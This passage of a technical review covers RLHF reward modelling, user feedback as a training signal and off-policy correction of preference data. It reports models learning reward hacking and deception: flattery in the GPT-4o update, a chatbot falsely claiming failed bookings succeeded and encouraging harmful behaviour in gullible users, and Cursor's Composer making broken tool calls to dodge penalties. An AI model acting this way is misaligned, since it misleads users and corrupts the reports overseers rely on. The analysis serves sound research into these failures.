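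The tampered comparisons also affected models that had no such link. Hahm and colleagues used them to train reward models for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. PPO then raised the share of answers with "AI" from 10 to 21 per cent for Qwen and from 11 to 15 per cent for Llama. These increases were much smaller than in the altered model, whose own answers also contained the link. But a small amount of such data may be enough to distort a reward model. When 5 per cent of the pairs had "AI" only in the preferred answer and the rest came from an ordinary dataset, best-of-N selection amplified the use of the word about as much as with the full tampered dataset.

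Collecting new comparisons after each round of training eventually slowed the growth, because nearly all the new answers by then contained "AI", and comparing two such answers does not teach the reward model to favour the word. By the fifth round the increase was much smaller, but quality also improved more slowly. Three reward models designed to resist irrelevant features did no better under PPO. With one, the word spread to every answer, and the other two limited both the word and the gain in quality. To find affected prompts, another test flagged those for which the model's answers fell into two distinct groups with different rewards, but more than half of the flagged prompts did not contain the trigger.

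The effect does not require the model to know anything about its training, although the word "tampering" suggests intent. The experiment shows that RLHF can amplify a planted link between a feature and quality, but Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their main case is extreme because nearly any annotator would choose a safe, useful answer over a harmful one. The version with a slight difference in quality is probably closer to what developers would encounter.

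### Evidence from released models

OLMo 3, an open model, provides some evidence that links nobody planted in the data can matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Part of the data for that stage paired preferred answers from one model with rejected answers from another. The researchers trained 15 more models on different pairings and found that the new model's sycophancy closely followed the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that supplied the answers. A trait that was more common in the model supplying the preferred answers could therefore spread even though nobody had labelled it as desirable.

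*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes much less sycophancy to this stage. It measured how often pressure from users led models to wrong answers on mathematical and medical questions. In OLMo 3, DPO added 2.2 percentage points to this rate, supervised fine-tuning added 8.0, and the final stage, which uses a program to check answers and no preference labels, added 11.7. The two papers used different tests, and sycophancy covers several behaviours that can arise at different times. In all the model families that *Don't Blame The Preferences* examined, emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, while the tendency to accept the user's framing was already present in the pretrained models.

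## Can user reactions to chatbots serve as training signals?

Companies pay annotators to compare answers, but ordinary users react to chatbots for free by pressing thumbs-up buttons, copying answers, complaining or leaving. Search engines have relied on similar behaviour for years, but chatbots record less of it because they usually give a single answer instead of a list of results to click on. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tries mouse and eye movements as substitutes and reports that they vary widely and depend strongly on the length of the answer.

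### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained language models on heart reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. A user has to hold down on a message and select the heart, and only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one. They preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were more closely associated with users coming back. If the share of a new user's messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

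To build a reward model, the researchers collected a million messages along with the conversation before each one. They labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. Because hearts were very rare, they oversampled messages with hearts to make up 10 per cent of the data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every message, which raises the predicted probabilities but does not change their order.

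Unlike standard RLHF data, this dataset has only one answer per prompt. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a reward model on only one answer from each pair in a public preference dataset. It was about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs.

The heart model was good at forecasting heart reactions. The researchers used it to score the answers that ten earlier chatbot models, none of them trained on hearts, gave to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested those models on real users.

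They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' comparisons, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Two versions also used the heart reward. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
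| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, far more than chance would explain. The smaller increase is less certain because its p-value is 0.034 and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model trained on annotators' judgements. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means the lower-scoring answer would win about 44 per cent of comparisons.

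The heart-trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but their answers barely changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone.

### Why the models said goodbye

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, after they have thanked the chatbot for its help and it has said goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A goodbye is a sign that a conversation has ended well, but saying it earlier does not make the conversation better.

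Training on the heart reward still made goodbyes more common. The most heavily trained version sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, which tend to keep a conversation going.

More frequent use of "bye" accounts for little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" get twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent adds only about 2 per cent to the total. The other 26 points must come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

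The researchers could not have detected this from the correlation of 0.95, because the versions that the heart model scored higher did get more hearts. The mistake was to treat more hearts as evidence of better answers. Similarly, models trained on Baidu's search log could get better at predicting clicks without getting better at ranking documents.

Treating silence as a negative label also distorts the reward. Suppose factual answers satisfy 80 per cent of users, and one satisfied user in 2,000 leaves a heart. Farewells satisfy 50 per cent, and one satisfied user in 250 leaves a heart. Factual answers then get hearts 0.04 per cent of the time and farewells 0.2 per cent, so the reward model learns to score farewells higher, although they satisfy fewer people. Nearly all the satisfied users left no heart and were therefore wrongly labelled as negatives.

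Refusals have the same problem, because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues tried to filter these examples out with a safety classifier, but this hardly reduced the bias, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. They suggest that future work count hearts only for answers that already score high on helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update

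According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It did so because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

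This can happen without any single reward changing. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.3 higher than flattery on the primary reward and 0.5 lower on the thumbs reward. The correction leads by 0.14 overall if the rewards are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, but flattery leads by 0.02 if the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, and further training then favours flattery.

The live tests before the release did not reveal the problem, because the small group of people who tried the update liked it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so the test shared the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It has since said it will block releases over problems like this even when live tests look good.

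OpenAI's account gives no measurements, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

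### Users who are easy to please

A chatbot can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3, then repeatedly collected its conversations with the simulated users and trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

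In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged drug use, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

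Another experiment with conversations about personal problems used a more realistic mix of users, in which only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged them to continue their harmful behaviour and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98 per cent did not prevent this, because a language model can give different answers to different prompts, and training rewards whatever works for each kind of user. A model trained on paid annotators' ratings has fewer opportunities to tailor its answers in this way, since it usually has no information about the person who will judge them.

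This kind of targeting is hard to see in averages. If approval among the 2 per cent rises from 20 to 90 per cent and stays the same for everyone else, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like an improvement in a live test.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and they showed no difference when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking.

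All the users were simulated, and their descriptions made the susceptible ones easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted when they did not tell the model that these users were gullible. It is unknown how many real users would reward such behaviour or how easily a model could recognise them.

### Praise and complaints in conversation

Users also comment on answers in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people test and compare language models, and WildChat from people who used a free GPT service in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and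 praise was rare.

Praise was a poor guide to good answers. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also lower in quality, and many came from people trying to get around a model's safety training, who praised the model when it complied. A model trained to repeat praised answers would therefore learn from some of its worst ones.

Detecting feedback automatically was also difficult. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

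Liu and colleagues trained small models with several kinds of feedback data. The table shows the scores of one of them, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users:

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
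| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using feedback only as a good or bad label barely changed the MT-Bench score and lowered the WildBench score. It helped another model, Mistral-7B, but far less than imitating GPT-4o-mini did. Complaints were more useful when GPT-4o-mini could read what the user wanted, at least on short questions. The researchers suggest that this teaches a model to guess unstated wishes, which could do harm when the instructions are precise.

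### Systems in use in 2026

Two reports from 2026 describe companies using such reactions in products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five reactions, including hearts, thumbs-down and whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. Only the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up were consistent enough to keep, and the team used them to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team also filtered these comparisons by differences in length and emoji count, to stop the reward model from relying on those features.

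Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement in week-long live tests, with gains of up to 19.4 per cent in engagement depth. But engagement was also the team's goal, and the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan shows that people can spend more time on a service without being better off. Nie and colleagues call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

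Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns programmers' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer. The company can release a new version every five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Response times also fell by 10.3 per cent, which may have pleased users too. The company gives no margins of error.

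Missing data caused one of Cursor's problems. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the developers had been discarding examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. If Composer succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting the task earns −0.4 on average. Composer began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty because those examples were discarded. The developers stopped this by counting broken calls as failures.

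Composer also learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of exploitation easier to notice than simulations do. In this case, though, the developers noticed it by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

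### Modelling silence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for silence directly. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if it satisfies her and she is disposed to copy it. Someone who asks for a formula may paste it into a document, while someone having a casual chat rarely copies anything, however much she enjoys it. Every answer therefore belongs to one of four groups:

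| | Disposed to copy | Not disposed to copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | Copies | Does not copy |
| **Not satisfied** | Does not copy | Does not copy |

The log identifies only the group that copies. For each prompt and answer, one neural network estimates the probability $s$ that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the probability $t$ that she is disposed to copy. If she did not copy, the probabilities of the other three groups are

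$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{satisfied, not disposed}) &= \frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}\\
P(\text{not satisfied, disposed}) &= \frac{(1-s)\,t}{1-st}\\
P(\text{neither}) &= \frac{(1-s)(1-t)}{1-st}
\end{aligned}$$

With $s=0.6$ and $t=0.5$, these are about 43, 29 and 29 per cent, so an uncopied answer counts as 43 per cent positive and 57 per cent negative. A naive learner would count it as entirely negative.

Training alternates between calculating these probabilities and using them as labels for the two networks. Let $w$ be the probability that the user was satisfied and $v$ the probability that she was disposed to copy, given what she did. Both equal 1 if she copied. The losses, averaged over all the answers, are

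$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{satisfaction}} &= -\big[w\log s + (1-w)\log(1-s)\big]\\
L_{\text{disposition}} &= -\big[v\log t + (1-v)\log(1-t)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The formulas are the same as in regression-EM for search clicks, with satisfaction in place of relevance and the disposition to copy in place of examination.

Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with 15 other methods on three preference datasets. They measured how well each method recovered the original labels with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time:

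| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPS did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer and only slightly better on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that such methods do poorly because they treat uncopied answers as negatives, which weighting does not fix. ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

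They also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge how often these models answered harmful requests safely. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the naive reward with ImplicitRM raised the safety score from 0.84 to 0.93 on HarmBench, from 0.90 to 0.97 on StrongReject and from 0.77 to 0.88 on WildGuardMix. The best of the other methods scored 0.91, 0.94 and 0.84, respectively.

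### Is the method unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that the satisfaction loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. An answer gets copied with probability $st$, and in that case $w=1$. Otherwise $w$ is the probability that the user was satisfied but not disposed to copy. The average label is therefore

$$st\cdot 1 + (1-st)\cdot\frac{s(1-t)}{1-st} = st + s(1-t) = s$$

This is the true satisfaction rate, as the proof requires. But the method calculates the group probabilities from its own estimates of $s$ and $t$, so the proof assumes that the satisfaction estimate is already right.

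Suppose the true values are $s=0.6$ and $t=0.5$, so users copy an answer 30 per cent of the time, but the networks estimate $s=0.9$ and $t=1/3$. The product is still 0.3. An uncopied answer gets a label of $0.9\times(2/3)/0.7=0.86$, and the average label is $0.3+0.7\times0.86=0.9$. This equals the wrong estimate of $s$, so training does not correct it. The same happens for every pair of values whose product is 0.3, because the copies determine only the product.

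Moving documents between ranks solves this problem in search, but ImplicitRM has no equivalent of rank, because both networks receive the same representation of the prompt and answer. The networks also have the same design and the same form of loss, so they would fit the copies equally well if they were swapped. If they started with identical parameters, they would stay identical and both would estimate 0.55, the square root of 0.3. So the data don't determine which network measures satisfaction.

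The good results in the experiments depend on how the researchers simulated the copies. They divided the explicit labels in all three datasets into satisfied and unsatisfied. They then treated every satisfied user and half of the unsatisfied ones as disposed to copy, and hid or restored positive labels at random to reach a chosen share. A satisfied user was therefore equally likely to copy a formula or a friendly remark, so the simulation leaves out the difference between kinds of answers that the method was designed to correct.

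With copies like these, even a naive learner would eventually rank the answers correctly, because each answer's copy rate is the same fraction of its satisfaction rate. But the learner would underestimate satisfaction, which lowers its $R^2$. If half of the answers satisfy users and users copy half of those, a model that identifies every satisfying answer but gives it a probability of 0.5 gets an $R^2$ of only 0.5. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from correcting the overall level of the predictions.

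The safety results are also limited because the simulation equated satisfaction with low severity of harm, so its users copied safe answers and never harmful ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, real users praised models for complying with harmful requests, and at Meta they rarely left hearts on refusals. ImplicitRM treats every copy as a sign of satisfaction, so it would learn to favour harmful answers that people copied.

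Differences in how readily people copy answers matter less when they depend only on the prompt. If people seldom copy anything from a casual chat, every answer to a casual prompt loses the same proportion of its copies, and the most satisfying answer is still copied most. This helps because RLHF compares answers to the same prompt. But if people copy tables more readily than equally good paragraphs, the company cannot tell from the log whether they like tables better or just find them worth pasting elsewhere. It could find out by asking a random sample of users whether the answer helped, as long as those who reply are typical of the rest.

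## Can preference data from one model train another?

Collecting new human comparisons for every version of a model costs too much. Developers therefore reuse comparisons of answers from an earlier version or from other companies' models, even when the model in training would no longer write anything similar.

### How the reward model falls behind

The mismatch arises even within a single run of standard RLHF, because each update moves the language model's answers further from those that annotators compared. Eventually the reward model's score may keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Ackermann and colleagues argue that one cause of overoptimisation would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

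Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. The reward model can't learn this because it can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each extra word. The fine-tuned model mostly writes 50 to 150 words, so the reward model learns to add points for length. Training then pushes the language model to write 300-word answers, although people would prefer shorter ones, because each extra word still earns points. More comparisons from the fine-tuned model would only teach the reward model the same rule.

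To put this generally, let $\pi_1$ be the fine-tuned model, $\pi_i$ the current one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ the reward model's average loss on pairs of answers from $\pi$. Unlimited comparisons lead to the parameters $\theta^{\circ}$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}$. The engineer now needs the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}$, and by definition

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^{*})$$

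The two sides are generally equal only at the first update. If the reward model could reproduce people's preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for every mix of answers, and the old comparisons would eventually be enough. Ackermann and colleagues assume it can't reproduce them exactly, which seems a safe assumption for a network that has to imitate human judgement.

They demonstrated the problem with a toy task in which an answer is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. Their reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate near the starting policy and became inaccurate as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then fell. In another run, they retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, reweighting the original comparisons to match the current policy. The policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds.

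### The weight of a comparison

An importance weight is the probability of a sample under the policy the engineer cares about, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For a comparison to enter the dataset, a prompt $x$ has to come up, the model has to write both answers, and the annotator has to prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The weight is therefore

$$w = \frac{P(x)\;\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\;\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

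Multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$ gives, on average, the loss on pairs from the current model. In the example above, the few old answers longer than 200 words would count for much more, and the reward model would learn to subtract points for length.

Search engineers have to estimate how likely people are to notice a result, but here the engineer can calculate both probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. The engineer can run a logged answer through both models and multiply its token probabilities to get the answer's probability under each. This requires access to the model that wrote the answer.

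The probability of the annotator's choice appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. The weight therefore corrects for which answers the annotators saw, but not for any bias in their choices. Suppose annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user to an equally good correction in 55 of 100 comparisons. If each comparison gets a weight of 3 because the current model is more likely to write such pairs, the totals become 165 and 135. The agreeing answer still wins 55 per cent of the time, and the reward model still learns to score it 0.2 higher than the correction.

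A successful correction could increase the effect of a bias. Suppose annotators favour agreement in 55 per cent of comparisons between the fine-tuned model's clumsy answers, but in 70 per cent of comparisons between the smoother answers that the current model tends to write. The reweighted reward model learns the 70 per cent preference because that figure more accurately predicts how these annotators would judge the current model.

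### How large the weights get

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the current model gives each token 1.02 times the probability that the old model did, an answer of 200 tokens gets a ratio of $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. A pair of such answers gets a weight of about 2,750. With a ratio of 0.98 per token, the pair's weight would be about 0.0003. Two comparisons whose ratios per token differ by 0.04 can therefore differ in weight by a factor of about nine million.

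When a few comparisons have most of the weight, a large dataset contains little information. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If 100 of 10,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of about 0.5, the dataset is only about as informative as 400 equally weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the dataset grows, but their bound on its error is proportional to the largest possible weight $W$. Keeping the same guarantee therefore requires about $W^2$ times as many comparisons, which is more than seven million times as many if $W$ is 2,750.

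The old data may also contain nothing relevant. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the current model's answers, so if it reaches 20, a typical answer from the current model is about 485 million times as likely as it was under the old one. Although language models give every possible answer a probability above zero, a dataset of a few hundred thousand comparisons would probably include no answers like it, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

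Engineers can limit the weights at the price of some bias. Clipping caps them at a chosen maximum. Flattening raises them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so that 1 keeps them as they are and 0 makes them all equal. A third method divides by a mixture of the two models' probabilities:

$$w_{\alpha} = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, no weight can exceed 10.

Ackermann and colleagues used both $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.001$ in their main language-model experiments. The mixture reduces the weight of 2,750 to about 10, and flattening reduces that to 1.002. The weight of 0.0003 becomes 0.992, so even these extreme comparisons count almost equally. The researchers describe the flattening as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios, but a geometric mean over their 106-token chat answers would need an exponent of about 0.01, ten times larger than the one they used.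 They tried 0.01 in one test, and the model's win rate was the same as with 0.001.

### Retraining in stages

Exact correction would require a new reward model after every update of the language model, which is impractical. Ackermann and colleagues instead propose off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), which works in stages. It begins like standard RLHF, with an unweighted reward model and PPO, but pauses after 100,000 training samples. OCRM then calculates the weight of every original comparison under the current model, retrains the reward model with those weights, and resumes PPO. From then on, the KL penalty measures distance from the model at the start of the stage, where the new reward model should be most accurate. OCRM also resets the network that PPO uses to predict future rewards, then repeats the process.

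To test the method without paying annotators, the researchers had a strong public reward model, Skywork-Reward, label about 278,000 pairs of answers. The same model later judged how often each trained model's answers beat a set of reference answers. The summarisation task used Reddit posts, and the chat task used short instructions:

| Task and model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | Standard RLHF | OCRM, three stages |
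|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat standard RLHF by 9 to 28 percentage points on summaries and by about 3 in chat. The largest gain partly reflects a weak baseline, since standard RLHF did much worse than DPO on that model. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. In another summarisation test, GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the final comparisons. OCRM won 70 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent for standard RLHF.

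The method's three stages took 653 minutes on eight processors, about 19% more than the 549 minutes for standard RLHF. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a rival method that samples ten new answers to each prompt and has software label them. The software groups the answers by meaning and treats one from the largest group as the winner. The rival method did worse than standard RLHF in three of four tests.

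It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, the researchers added parts of the method one at a time:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| With the reset only | 60.0% |
| With the moving KL reference only | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for most of the gain, and retraining with weights adds between one and four points. Standard RLHF's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three runs. Since flattening makes the weights almost equal, the gain from retraining might come from training a second reward model whose accidental errors differ from the first one's. Ackermann and colleagues did not test retraining with equal weights, which would have settled this. Weakening the KL penalty alone helped standard RLHF but did not match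 OCRM.

These tests also could not detect a bias in the labels. The model that labelled the data also judged the results, so if it gave higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, a trained model that produced more of that feature would have looked better. In the main tests the labels had no noise, because the researchers always recorded the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Human annotators are far less consistent, and a single mistaken label with a large weight could seriously harm training.

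### When the answers came from other models

OCRM requires the probability of every logged answer under the model that wrote it. Engineers can't calculate this for UltraFeedback, whose answers come from several models, including GPT-4. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose weights calculated from the current model alone.

Their method, weighted preference optimisation, weights each labelled pair in the DPO loss by $\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)$. This weight is proportional to how often the pair would appear if they sampled pairs of answers from the current model $\pi_i$ and kept only those that already have a label in the dataset.

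Ackermann and colleagues object that this leaves out the division by $\pi_1$. Suppose the old model gave answer A to a prompt 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, while the current model gives each half the time. The correct weights for single answers are $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for A and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for B, which make the weighted data half A and half B. Weighting by the current probability alone gives both answers a weight of 0.5, so A still makes up 80 per cent of the weighted data. These weights would be exact only if the old model had been equally likely to write every possible answer, and this is not true of any useful language model. Ackermann and colleagues still accept the method as reasonable when the old probabilities cannot be calculated.

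In practice, Zhou and colleagues change the weights further. The probability of a long answer is minute, so they take a geometric mean over its tokens. Even then, a model's own answers get low weights on prompts where it is unsure what to write. They therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_i(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

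Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$, and the sum in the denominator covers every token $v$ the model might have written. If ten tokens are equally likely, each token's probability and the denominator are both 0.1, so the model's uncertainty no longer lowers the weight.

They tested this on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's. After adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers, a model based on Mistral won 24.4 per cent of comparisons when trained with the weights and 20.6 per cent when trained with ordinary DPO, averaged over five runs. Without the correction for uncertainty, it won 22.0 per cent. For Llama 3, the weights raised the win rate from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent.

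Ackermann and colleagues found less consistent benefits. In their six comparisons with DPO, the method did better in three and worse in three. The largest gain was 3.3 points and the largest loss was 3.1.

Zhou and colleagues also tried using the weight of only one answer in each pair. Using only the rejected answer's weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the preferred answer's weight usually did worse than using no weights. DPO trains the model to write more like the preferred answer and less like the rejected one. The model can still learn from a good answer from another source, but training it to avoid a mistake it would never make probably helps little.

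### Predicting what people would prefer

Old comparisons can also help a developer decide whether a new model is worth releasing. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies how to estimate a new model's value without asking people again. In its setting, a model lists $K$ answers in order and a person then ranks the same answers. The model's value is the probability that its first answer is also the person's favourite.

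Three estimators from click correction have been adapted to train one model on preference data from another. The direct method needs an accurate reward model, inverse propensity scoring needs both models' probabilities for whole ordered lists, and the doubly robust estimator needs either the reward model or the probabilities to be correct, not both.

Bhargava and colleagues reduce the variance by weighting sets of answers instead of ordered lists. Suppose the old model put answer A above answer B and the person preferred B. If the new model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.3, it would put B first 75 per cent of the time, so this record counts as 0.75 of a success. The engineer then only has to correct for how likely each model was to choose this set. If people rank every available answer, there is only one possible set, so all the weights equal 1, even though seven answers, for example,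 can be ordered in 5,040 ways.

This works only if the order in which people see the answers does not affect how they rank them. The programmers who took the top completion 86 per cent of the time would violate that assumption, and the estimate would attribute some of the effect of position to the answers themselves.

In simulations with an accurate reward model, the set-based doubly robust estimator had the smallest errors. When the researchers added noise to the features, the direct method became worse than the weighted estimators, while the doubly robust ones were less affected. They also used 500 prompts from Nectar, each with seven answers that GPT-4 had ranked. They treated Microsoft's Phi-3 as the old model and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the new ones. Set-based weighting did best for lists of more than two answers, and weighting whole lists did worst throughout.

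The direct method did well on pairs. The top two answers to most prompts were about equally good, so a constant guess of one half was nearly right and the weights only added variance. Most RLHF data consist of pairs, so this result is more relevant than the success with longer lists.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a similar estimator to train a model. They estimate how often people would prefer the new model's answers to those of the reference policy, the model that wrote the logged ones. Let $\hat g(y,y')$ be the predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's probability under the new model divided by its estimated probability under the reference policy. For a logged pair $y_1, y_2$, with $Z=1$ if the person preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

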